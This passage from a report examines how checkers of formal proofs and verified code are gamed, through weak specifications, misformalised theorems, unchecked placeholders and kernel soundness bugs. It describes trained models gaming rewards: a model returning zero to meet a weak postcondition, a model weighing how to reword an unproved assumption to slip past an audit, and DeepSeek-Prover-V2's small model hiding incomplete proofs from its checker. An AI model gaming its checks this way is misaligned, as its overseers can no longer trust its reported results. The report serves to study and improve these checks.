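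- The program may contain a false assumption. Verifiers let programmers mark a statement as assumed, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. Anything follows from a falsehood, so after the line "assume false" the verifier treats every remaining obligation as proved. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof.

Weak postconditions and contradictory preconditions are loopholes if they were in the specification the search received. If the search rewrote the specification, the program does not meet the original, and a checker that does not detect the change has made a false acceptance. An unproved assumption also leads to a false acceptance if the checker counts the program as verified.

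### What verified-code experiments have found

Bursuc and colleagues tested off-the-shelf language models in 2025 on thousands of tasks that required both a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Before running the verifier, the researchers screened each answer for known ways of bypassing it, including some they had seen models use during the experiments. The success rates exclude answers the screen caught, but they include programs that met a weak specification, such as one that was supposed to remove duplicates from a list but returned an empty list. Some specifications were weak because people had left out part of the task, and others because a language model had dropped conditions when translating them from one language to another.

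Weak specifications are a greater danger when a model writes them, because it can make its own task easier. Two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, include writing specifications among their tasks. AlphaVerus, a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus and learns from the verifier's responses, needed a filter for trivial programs. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in Dafny2Verus, a collection of Verus programs, had preconditions or postconditions that were true by definition, which made verification trivial. A language model judged each task five times, and only 67 tasks passed the majority vote.

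*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing code. It explains that training can favour empty specifications, because one that the verifier proves at once can earn more reward than a meaningful one that it fails to prove. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for specifications such as "ensures true" or "requires false", or for answers that contain assumptions or change the code. *Re:Form* (2025) instead rewards a specification that is at least as strong as a reference, meaning that it accepts at least as many inputs and guarantees at least as much about the result. That rules out empty specifications, but someone has to supply a good reference first.

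Training can teach a model to exploit weak specifications even when it cannot change them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for tasks from a collection of ordinary programming problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out tasks that the training software had logged, and found that they had become short and repetitive. In one task, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, and the model's program returned zero.

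In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as a hack because the model did not work out the algorithm. The program was still correct, so the specification failed only as a training exercise. The model also drifted towards programs that compiled but did not verify, which earned partial reward. The five logged tasks are enough to identify these behaviours but too few to determine how much of the increase in reward came from them.

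Tan next asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues for difficulty, faithfulness to the informal description and how much of the solution they revealed. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the original source. The filter also removed easy tasks, so these counts do not show how many specifications were bad. On the filtered set, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Part of this drop may have come from simultaneous changes to the tasks and answer format.

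A larger model with 30 billion parameters did better on the filtered tasks. It could read the verifier's error messages and try each task up to four times. The share of held-out tasks it verified rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% matches the smaller model's final reward after one attempt, so the abstract appears to compare two different systems.

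### What a full specification leaves open

A specification that defines what a feature must do for every input would have ruled out most of GenProg's patches. A patch that deletes a lightly tested feature would fail, because the verifier also covers the inputs that the tests omitted. Dafny's verifier checks the program's text without running it, so the program cannot detect a test run or delete target files during verification.

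The specification still has to include everything that matters, which becomes harder as tasks grow. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of small Dafny programs, and 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which uses real problems from widely used Python projects. Even a complete specification leaves out properties nobody thought to formalise, such as the running time of the slow search in *Vero*'s sorted containers.

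A proof may also concern a different program from the one that people will use. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues asked a 35-billion-parameter model to write both a verified program that captured the behaviour a bug fix required and a patch to the project itself. The verifier checked only the separate program, while the project's hidden tests checked the patch. Before further training on this task, 76.1% of attempts on held-out problems included a fully verified program, but only 59.6% included a patch that passed the tests. At least 16.5% of attempts therefore combined a valid proof with a failed patch. Nothing indicates that the model was gaming the verifier in these cases. Turning the verified behaviour into a working change in a large project was a separate task.

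### Where gaming was absent or rare

Difficulty alone does not cause a model to game a check. In the train experiment, GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hardest tasks with a real rule and failed the rest without taking any shortcuts. A model also doesn't need to game the check to score well. GPT-5 had the best results on those tasks and took one shortcut on the hardest 250.

Gaming was also rare in the main experiments that Ma and colleagues ran on verified code. They kept each specification fixed and checked every submission for changes to it and for unproved assumptions. A program that verified only because of such an assumption scored lower than no answer. By the end of training, almost none of the 35-billion-parameter model's submissions failed this audit on DafnyBench, and 0.4% failed it on SWE-Proof tasks that required new code. The model's programs passed both the verifier and the audit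 on 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks that required new code and on all such SWE-Proof tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, passed both on 97.6% of the same DafnyBench tasks, so at most 2.4% of its final answers could have failed the audit.

In these experiments, the model could not change the specifications, and the reward removed any advantage from using the known bypasses. Ma and colleagues did not report a version without the audit, so the results do not show how often the model would have cheated if cheating had been rewarded. The audit detects only the bypasses on its list and does not check whether the original specification is a good one.

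In one logged attempt from the training, the task had a specification that no program could satisfy. The model worked out that no solution existed and added an unproved assumption. The verifier then reported every obligation as proved, but the audit rejected the answer. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

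## Can a correct proof prove the wrong statement?

A valid proof can establish something other than what people wanted to know. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one is a misformalisation, and a proof of it is a loophole. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the original problem may remain unsolved.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

Contradictory hypotheses are the most damaging, because a theorem whose hypotheses cannot all be true is vacuously true, meaning it holds whatever its conclusion is. Contradictory preconditions in a program's specification have the same effect. One exercise concerned a linear function T that turns pairs of whole numbers into whole numbers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = -5. The Lean version declared these values as axioms about every linear function instead of as conditions on T. The function that always returns 0 is linear,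 so the axioms imply that 0 = 3, and a prover can derive any theorem from that.

The exercise came from ProverBench, a set of test problems that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025. In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems contained declared axioms. Not all of these axioms were contradictory, and some only restated an earlier part of the same exercise.

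Lean's arithmetic conventions cause subtler errors. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so its mathematical library defines division by zero as zero. The claim that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, because x = 0 satisfies it. Subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 - 5 = 0, and "a - b is never negative" becomes a theorem. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/4 = 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who allows for them, but they are easy to overlook because the formulas look the same as they do on paper.

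Errors also arise from quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". Another ProverBench exercise was to prove that infinitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q² of a given number. The formal version required a fraction for every natural number n but did not require the fractions to differ, so a single fraction could serve for every n. Erdős problem 944, an open problem about graphs (networks of points joined by edges), is to determine whether a graph with a certain property exists for every k of at least 4 and every r of at least 1. The formal version fixed the set of points before choosing k and r, so the same set had to work for all of them. Unlike the ProverBench error, this misplaced quantifier made the condition stricter.

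*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems, that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. The contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations, which the paper sorts by cause:

| Type | Cause | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The translation drops a hypothesis or uses the wrong quantifier or connective | 140 |
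| Semantic | The translator overlooks how Lean represents numbers or operations | 103 |
| Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, usually through a typing error | 15 |
| Syntactic | A bracket or similar symbol is in the wrong place | 9 |
| Mathematical | The original problem contains a mistake | 1 |

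About 87% of the errors arose in translation. In the other 39 cases, the informal text was incomplete or wrong, so even a perfect translation would have produced the wrong statement.

### The case of mathd_algebra_275

The best-known example comes from miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems for comparing theorem provers. Problem mathd_algebra_275 is to find (∜11)^(6x + 2), given that (∜11)^(3x - 3) = 1/5. Because 6x + 2 = 2(3x - 3) + 8, the answer is (1/5)² × 11², or 121/25.

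The Lean version has the fourth root of 11 as 11^(1/4). Lean treats the 1 and the 4 in that exponent as natural numbers, so 1/4 is 0 and 11^(1/4) is 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the hypothesis amounts to 1 = 1/5. No x satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuously true.

In the discussion that Rute started, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, had proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from this hypothesis. Another model, Kimina-Prover, had not proved it. The company Harmonic had already corrected the problem in its edition of miniF2F, but several editions were in circulation. Zhu submitted a correction to the Kimina team's edition, and the team adopted it the same day.

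The participants showed that the statement was vacuous and that DeepSeek's proof relied on the contradiction. Zhu suggested that the model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning, but nobody in the discussion tested this. Jason Rute also raised the possibility that contradictory axioms had inflated the model's score on ProverBench.

The proof is weak evidence for Zhu's suggestion. A single standard simplification command reduces the hypothesis to a falsehood, which completes the proof. A model that routinely simplifies its hypotheses would find this proof without having learned anything about misstated problems. A better test would compare how often the model proves vacuous statements before and after reinforcement learning. The benchmark counts the proof as a success either way.

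### How common misstatements are

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, listed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) audited the published proofs of several provers. Its software inspects the axioms behind each proof, looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples through the statement's negation, and scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one. All 438 of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs passed even the strict version of the axiom check, but the alignment score marked 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the benchmark's test half as misaligned.

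The score uses SBERT, a language model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Yang and colleagues compared their result with ReForm, an earlier project in which experts judged the statements. The two rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the experts' rate was between 14.0% and 16.4%.

This agreement supports the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. If the score flagged 15 of 100 statements and the experts flagged 16 different ones, the rates would differ by only one percentage point, but the score would have missed every error. The rate also depends on the cutoff below which a score counts as misaligned. Textual similarity is a poor tool for finding errors like the one in mathd_algebra_275, where the right and wrong versions differ only in the type of number in an exponent. Someone would have to compare the score's verdicts with the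 experts' on each statement before relying on the score to pick out faulty ones.

A misaligned statement is not necessarily easier than the original. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 randomly sampled statements, none of them open problems, which found that at least 14 were misaligned. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as stated. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could produce a false success.

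Even if only 3% of the statements are misformalised, they can account for most of a prover's successes when the real problems are hard. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 open problems, and 30 of them are easy only because they were formalised incorrectly. If a prover solves those 30 and 1% of the rest, three-quarters of its roughly 40 successes are proofs of the wrong statement. The acceptance formula b/(a + b) shows the same effect when the value of a is very small. Provers such as AlphaProof regularly attempt to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and people who inspect the results find mostly misformalisations.

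### Open problems that were easier than they looked

Many of the known cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed a great many. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and Formal Conjectures includes Lean versions of many.

Problem 128 is whether a graph on n points must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half of the points has more than n²/50 edges. The website's wording omitted "induced". An induced subgraph keeps every edge between the chosen points, but an ordinary subgraph may drop some or all of those edges. Without that word, no graph could satisfy the condition, so the claim was vacuously true, like mathd_algebra_275.

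Problem 918 concerns a very large infinite graph and the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. In the intended version, certain smaller subgraphs need at most as many colours as there are natural numbers. A 1969 paper by Erdős omitted "at most" and so required exactly that many. A subgraph without edges needs only one colour, so commenters on the website could immediately answer no. AlphaProof then found a trivial solution to the version with induced subgraphs.

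The source's statement of Problem 728 contained a mistake. The problem involves whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b - n)!, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. For given positive constants ε and C, both a and b must exceed εn, and a + b must exceed n + C log n. If a = n, both products equal n!·b!, so the divisibility condition holds for every b. Any sufficiently large b therefore solves the problem whenever ε is below 1.

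The corrected statement requires ε to be small and a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ is a larger constant. The trick with a = n now fails for large n, because b would have to be greater than εn and less than C′ log n. In January 2026, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof based on an informal argument from the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature.

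An error in the formal statement doesn't always invalidate the result. The Lean version of problem 124 contained an unintended hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

A faithful formal statement may also cover only part of a problem. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with AlphaProof, attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. *Formal Conjectures* counts these as nine Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that they belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the system settled only two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

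The seventh, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set as N grows. This share may settle on one value or keep moving between an upper and a lower limit. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for sets whose share settles on one value and proved it for the upper limit. The lower-limit version is still open, although Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved.

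### Why the kernel cannot catch it

A kernel does not take the informal problem as input, so no improvement to the kernel would expose a mismatch between that problem and the formal statement. The kernel also could not simply reject theorems with contradictory hypotheses, because mathematicians use such hypotheses deliberately in proofs by contradiction, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of hypotheses is contradictory.

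The meaning of a statement also depends on every definition it uses, so someone who reads only the theorem can miss an error. One definition in Formal Conjectures was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true.

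The risk grows with the number of definitions the statement depends on. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 is wrong. Definitions that appear only inside the proof do not add to this risk, because they do not affect what the statement means.

Lean Pool, a collection of 129 projects with about 900,000 lines of Lean, relies on automatic checks and review by language models instead of the strict human review that Lean's main library requires. This lets the collection grow faster, but people who build on it may depend on definitions that no human expert has examined. The errors that survive may also be the harmful ones. If a machine writes both the definitions and the proofs, a mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove doesn't interrupt the work, while one that makes it unprovable does and is likely to be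 noticed.

Famous conjectures are safer because many people can examine one formal statement before anyone proves it. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, it used the statement already in Formal Conjectures with only technical changes. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another forum discussion, Timothy Chow argued that an ordinary theorem in a new paper is considerably harder, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem and the one in the paper are the same.

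### OpenAI's October 2026 release

Chow's concern applies to the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 with its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean would reject a formal proof that contained such an error, but it would accept a correct proof of a formal statement that had the wrong sign.

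Techno-Science, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* and Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* report that OpenAI had formalised only some of the proofs. None of the three describes a procedure for comparing the Lean statements with the manuscripts, so it is unclear from these reports how, or whether, OpenAI checked that they matched. Mediafax adds that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had asked for formalisations where possible and said its involvement did not validate the results.

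### Provers that expose the errors

A prover that exploits a faulty statement also reveals the fault to anyone who reads the proof. DeepSeek's proof of mathd_algebra_275 exposed an error that the Kimina team had missed in its own edition. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures run AlphaProof on new submissions to catch such errors before they enter the collection. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 also improved the informal version by showing that it needed several extra conditions, which Bloom's website now includes.

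Measuring the share of faulty statements also shows how much they could distort a benchmark score. In the audited sample of 100 statements, the three weakened ones could raise a prover's score by at most three percentage points, and the four unprovable ones limited it to 96%.

However, provers mainly expose errors that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. In seven of the 14 unfaithful statements, the error left a problem at least as hard as the original, and provers may never expose errors of that kind. Someone also has to read the proofs. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect every claimed solution to an open problem, which is practical while solutions are rare. Nobody could do this for the roughly 80 million formal problems on which AlphaProof trained.

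## Can a proof checker be made to accept a false theorem?

A proof checker can make a false acceptance, in which it passes a proof that doesn't establish the formal statement. This is different from accepting a valid proof of a misstated theorem. People have caused false acceptances in Rocq and Lean many times, and in 2026 they often used language models to help find the necessary bugs. In one case from 2025, a theorem prover seems to have learned to cause them during training.

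Lean has a proposition called False, which should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who gets Lean to accept one proof of False can use it to prove any statement and its negation. If the error that allows this is in the kernel, developers call it a soundness bug.

### The layers a Lean proof passes through

Lean's front end is everything between the text a user types and the kernel. It works out what each symbol means, runs the tactics, assembles the proof term, sends it to the kernel, and prints errors and warnings. Anyone who treats a file as proved because Lean printed no errors or warnings is trusting the front end to report every problem. The most important warning is for "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, because Lean will compile a file that uses it. Some tactics insert the placeholder themselves, so the word may not appear in the file.

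Users can extend Lean's front end. Lean is also a programming language, and a file can define new notation, tactics and metaprograms, which are programs that generate or change Lean code. These features give a file's author some control over how Lean reads it. *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, considered how a prover might abuse this. One participant, David Xu, posted a file that changed the meaning of the square root symbol and then proved that √2 = 2. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it received was true. A metaprogram can also run in the same process as the kernel, which Lean's developers already consider unsafe if the author might be malicious.

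Relying on the kernel means trusting that its developers implemented the rules of the logic correctly and that the theorem reached the kernel.

Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, and the command "#print axioms" lists the ones behind any theorem. If the list includes sorryAx, the axiom behind the "sorry" placeholder, the proof is unfinished. If it includes an axiom that the file's author added, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that if someone has declared a statement as an axiom, a prover can "prove" it by citing that axiom.

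Compiled evaluation is a shortcut for proofs by calculation, which can be slow when Lean's kernel carries out the calculation itself. The tactic "native_decide" compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and records the result as an additional axiom. Anyone who accepts such a proof is trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The compiler is a much larger program, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known bugs in code generation have led to proofs of False.

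In their audit, Yang and colleagues found that eleven of the 197 proofs that the developers of Kimina-Prover-72B released for miniF2F's test problems depend on compiled evaluation. The other 186 passed the strictest version of the axiom check. The eleven may well be correct, since most calculations don't trigger a compiler bug, but the kernel alone has not confirmed them.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unfinished proofs

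At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek released the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two versions, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The older provers in the paper's comparison solved at most eight. Both versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof that the checking software verified and 0 for any other.

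Ren and colleagues also described an unexpected finding under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". The small model had solved 13 problems that the large one had not, bringing the total to 62. Unlike the large model, it often used library functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The researchers suggested that this technique helped it with certain problems, and printed two of its proofs as examples.

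Neither example was a complete proof. On 1 May, Wang Jingting noticed that both used "apply?", a tactic that searches Lean's library for a result to finish the current step. It is meant for people still writing a proof. If it finds no such result, it prints suggestions and inserts the placeholder. Pietro Monticone then ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete. Forum members found one more case among the 439 proofs of miniF2F problems that DeepSeek had also released.

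That proof was supposed to show that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. This theorem is true and is usually proved with the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. The model stated that inequality as an intermediate step and used it to reach the conclusion, but did not finish proving it, so the file did not prove the theorem. The step is also false as the model wrote it, because it includes empty lists, for which Lean's conventions make the arithmetic mean 0 and the geometric mean 1.

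DeepSeek's software had apparently counted these proofs as complete because it relied on Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the prover before leaving the company, said version 1.5 checked proofs this way and version 2 should have used the same mechanism. Lean 4.9.0 normally gave a warning when "apply?" left a step unfinished. But in some proofs it printed neither a warning nor an error, even though it never added the theorem to its record of proved results. Thomas Zhu found that even a "proof" of False could pass a check based on these messages.

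Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Building the files with Lean's standard build tool would not have exposed the problem. Neither would lean4checker, which runs finished proofs through the kernel a second time, because Lean had never exported the theorem and there was nothing to recheck. The command that lists axioms would have exposed it by reporting that the theorem did not exist.

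Even that command was not fully reliable. While investigating, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the command fail to report the placeholder in an unfinished proof, although Lean did print an error. Forum members found the fault behind DeepSeek's proofs only in versions up to 4.12.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute it to all versions before 4.20.0, possibly because they treated the two bugs as one.

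### Did the model exploit a bug, or did the laboratory fail to check?

Jason Rute initially described the miniF2F proof as a likely example of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which "simply doesn't check the Lean kernel accepts the proof". He also objected to calling the bug a soundness bug, since the kernel had made no mistake, and Rute withdrew the term.

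The two descriptions are compatible. DeepSeek treated the absence of a warning as proof, and the model produced text that caused no warning. If DeepSeek had required the kernel to accept each theorem, the unfinished proofs would have earned no reward, whatever the model tried. Massot's description therefore points to this check as the immediate repair. Rute's raises the question of whether a model will learn to exploit the next gap during training, which depends on whether training taught this model to exploit this one.

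Zhu first thought the details of the faulty proofs were a coincidence. He changed his mind the next day, after noticing that the small model had introduced cardinal numbers into a problem that didn't need them, and that they helped hide the missing step. The "skill" in the paper now looked like a way around the checker. Xin added that he had never seen "apply?" in proofs by the previous version of the prover. *LeanTree* (2025), a study of proof search in Lean, also suggests that the small model might have learned to exploit the tactic while the large one did not.

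Rute objected that a trick that can prove anything should have spread to every problem, yet only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs used it. Leni Aniva replied that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model long enough for that to happen. Another possible reason is that miniF2F is comparatively easy. Even if the model tries the trick equally often on both benchmarks, the trick will account for a much larger share of its successes on PutnamBench, where real proofs are rare.

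In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the released small model on PutnamBench without further training and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some proofs passed the usual scan for the word "sorry" but still depended on the axiom behind "sorry".

| Attempts per problem | Unfinished proofs removed, independent attempts | Unfinished proofs removed, tree search |
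|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

In each round of the tree search, a language model suggests intermediate goals in ordinary language, and the prover attempts complete proofs based on each goal. Each branch's score includes a rating of how promising the goal looks and the share of attempts that compile without a visible placeholder. The search then spends more attempts on the branches with the highest scores, so an unfinished proof that passes this check would draw more attempts to its branch. This could account for the higher numbers, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search. Their results show that the behaviour was still present in the released model over a year later, so the two printed proofs were not isolated accidents.

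None of this shows what happened during training. DeepSeek has not published how often unfinished proofs earned a reward or whether they became more frequent as training continued, data that would directly test whether the model learned the trick from the reward. DeepSeek also trained the small model on output from the large model's reinforcement learning, so the small model may have picked up the trick from more than one source. Still, a frequent pattern that serves no mathematical purpose and gets around the check is hard to explain without the reward.

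### What the corrections changed

The PutnamBench result also drew public criticism. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had pointed to possibly misformalised problems and to the forum's doubts about the proofs. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, obtained the large model's proofs and ran them through SafeVerify, a program that compares each proof with a reference statement and checks its axioms. On 3 June he announced that all 49 had passed. But two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier to prove than intended. DeepSeek received the corrected statements, and the count fell to 47 out of 657. An online summary of the paper by Ren and colleagues also gives 47, but out of 658.

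The reduction from 49 to 47 therefore came from misstated theorems, not unfinished proofs. The unfinished proofs cast doubt on the small model's 13 additional problems, and thus on the combined total of 62.

DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to forum members who read the new version, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and said this behaviour was absent from the large model's outputs. *Prover Agent* (2025) compares its own system with DeepSeek's, using the revised results because they corrected for the bug.

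One forum member suspected that the large model had written the unfinished miniF2F proof, because the revised table of its results listed one fewer success in the relevant category. The original paper makes this less likely. It reports that the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 and a 7-billion-parameter prover together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems (220 of 244). The large model added only two more, both in a different category. The unfinished proof was therefore probably among the 220, although DeepSeek could have generated new proofs for the release.

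The revision also explains an apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues, who audited 438 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and found nothing wrong. DeepSeek originally released 439 proofs but had removed the unfinished one from the download by August 2025, so the audit probably used the revised files. If so, it shows that the remaining proofs are sound, but not that DeepSeek's own software had caught every bad one.

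Public releases do not always allow such an audit. Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" of another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the benchmark's statements, with the placeholder in place of each proof.

### Soundness bugs in the kernel

DeepSeek's unfinished proofs passed as complete because nobody checked that the kernel had accepted them. A bug in the kernel is more serious because the kernel's acceptance no longer shows that a proof is valid.

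In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. He found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The comparison was uneven because the model had better tips from experts for Rocq.

People found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel a few months later. The release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), dated 22 July, credit Patrick Hulin with finding one using the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. The developers noted that such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted, so the bug created no new kind of attack. It did not affect Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

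The bug that Lean fixed six days later, in version 4.32.2, did affect Comparator. The kernel omitted part of its type checking for an unusual kind of data type. The bug was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd.

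skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reposted long excerpts from the developers' account of what happened. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholder, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. The episode left the conjecture exactly where it had been, since the same bug would have served equally well to "prove" it.

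The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not share the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, but the test used an older version. The proof combined the two bugs. The official kernel failed to examine one part of the proof, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that same part.

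Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the common cause was the recent availability of models that could find such bugs. Another alternative kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied the official treatment of these data types.

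Lean's front end would have rejected the faulty definition behind Kumar's proof, but a metaprogram sent the definition directly to the kernel. A search that may write any Lean code can do the same. Restricting the search to sequences of approved tactics would block this route, provided that none of the tactics sends unchecked definitions to the kernel.

The two July reports led to a wider examination of the kernel. For version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, Lean's developers listed five soundness bugs, including those reported in July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affect people who use Comparator without an additional independent kernel. The developers also added several checks that did not address any known way of proving a falsehood.

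### A contradiction outside the kernel

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a problem in Lean's compiled evaluation. The company found it in September 2026 while trying out a code review procedure with GPT-5.6. For certain inputs, a function that extracts part of a text gave one answer under its logical definition and another when compiled. Lean could therefore prove that the function's output equaled both answers, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement. Trail of Bits chose to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic had recently announced a formal proof of 13 million lines.

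The kernel followed the rules, but one of the axioms it had been given was false, so this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. The axiom list for the short "proof" included the extra axiom from native_decide, so anyone who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The green or blue ticks in an editor don't provide this protection, and the editor in Trail of Bits' example marked the theorem as checked. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The bug had affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

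Fixing a bug in a proof checker doesn't help people who keep using an older version. When DeepSeek published its prover, it used a version of Lean that was about ten months old. According to Auguste Poiroux, the unfinished proofs would have caused no confusion in version 4.15.0. Laboratories have a practical reason to keep old versions, because updating can break existing proofs. When another forum member, RexWang, reran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in version 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because names in the library had changed. Someone training a prover has to choose between updating a large collection of proofs and continuing to use a checker with known bugs.

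### How often do kernels fail?

The available counts can't be used to compare how often soundness bugs have been found in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean over their histories. Stérin's seven proofs of False in Rocq came from a single search in one month, and the count of five soundness bugs in Lean covers less than three weeks of fixes. For Isabelle, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, says soundness bugs have been found in it and many other proof assistants, but gives no number.

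These counts also depend on how hard people look. If Stérin's search had been the only evidence, Lean's kernel would have seemed much safer than Rocq's. But by August, Lean's developers had fixed five soundness bugs in Lean, and unless all five entered the code after March, Stérin's search had missed some of them. A burst of discoveries can make a system look worse while its developers are improving it, and a system that nobody examines can go years without a reported bug.

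For ordinary mathematics, even several bugs a year may matter little, because a mathematician's mistake is unlikely to be one that exploits a bug in the kernel. Kumar's proof, for example, relied on a definition that people would not write by accident. A search that can write metaprograms could still find such a definition, because it keeps whatever the checker accepts, however strange.

### Bugs that people hunted and exploits that arose in training

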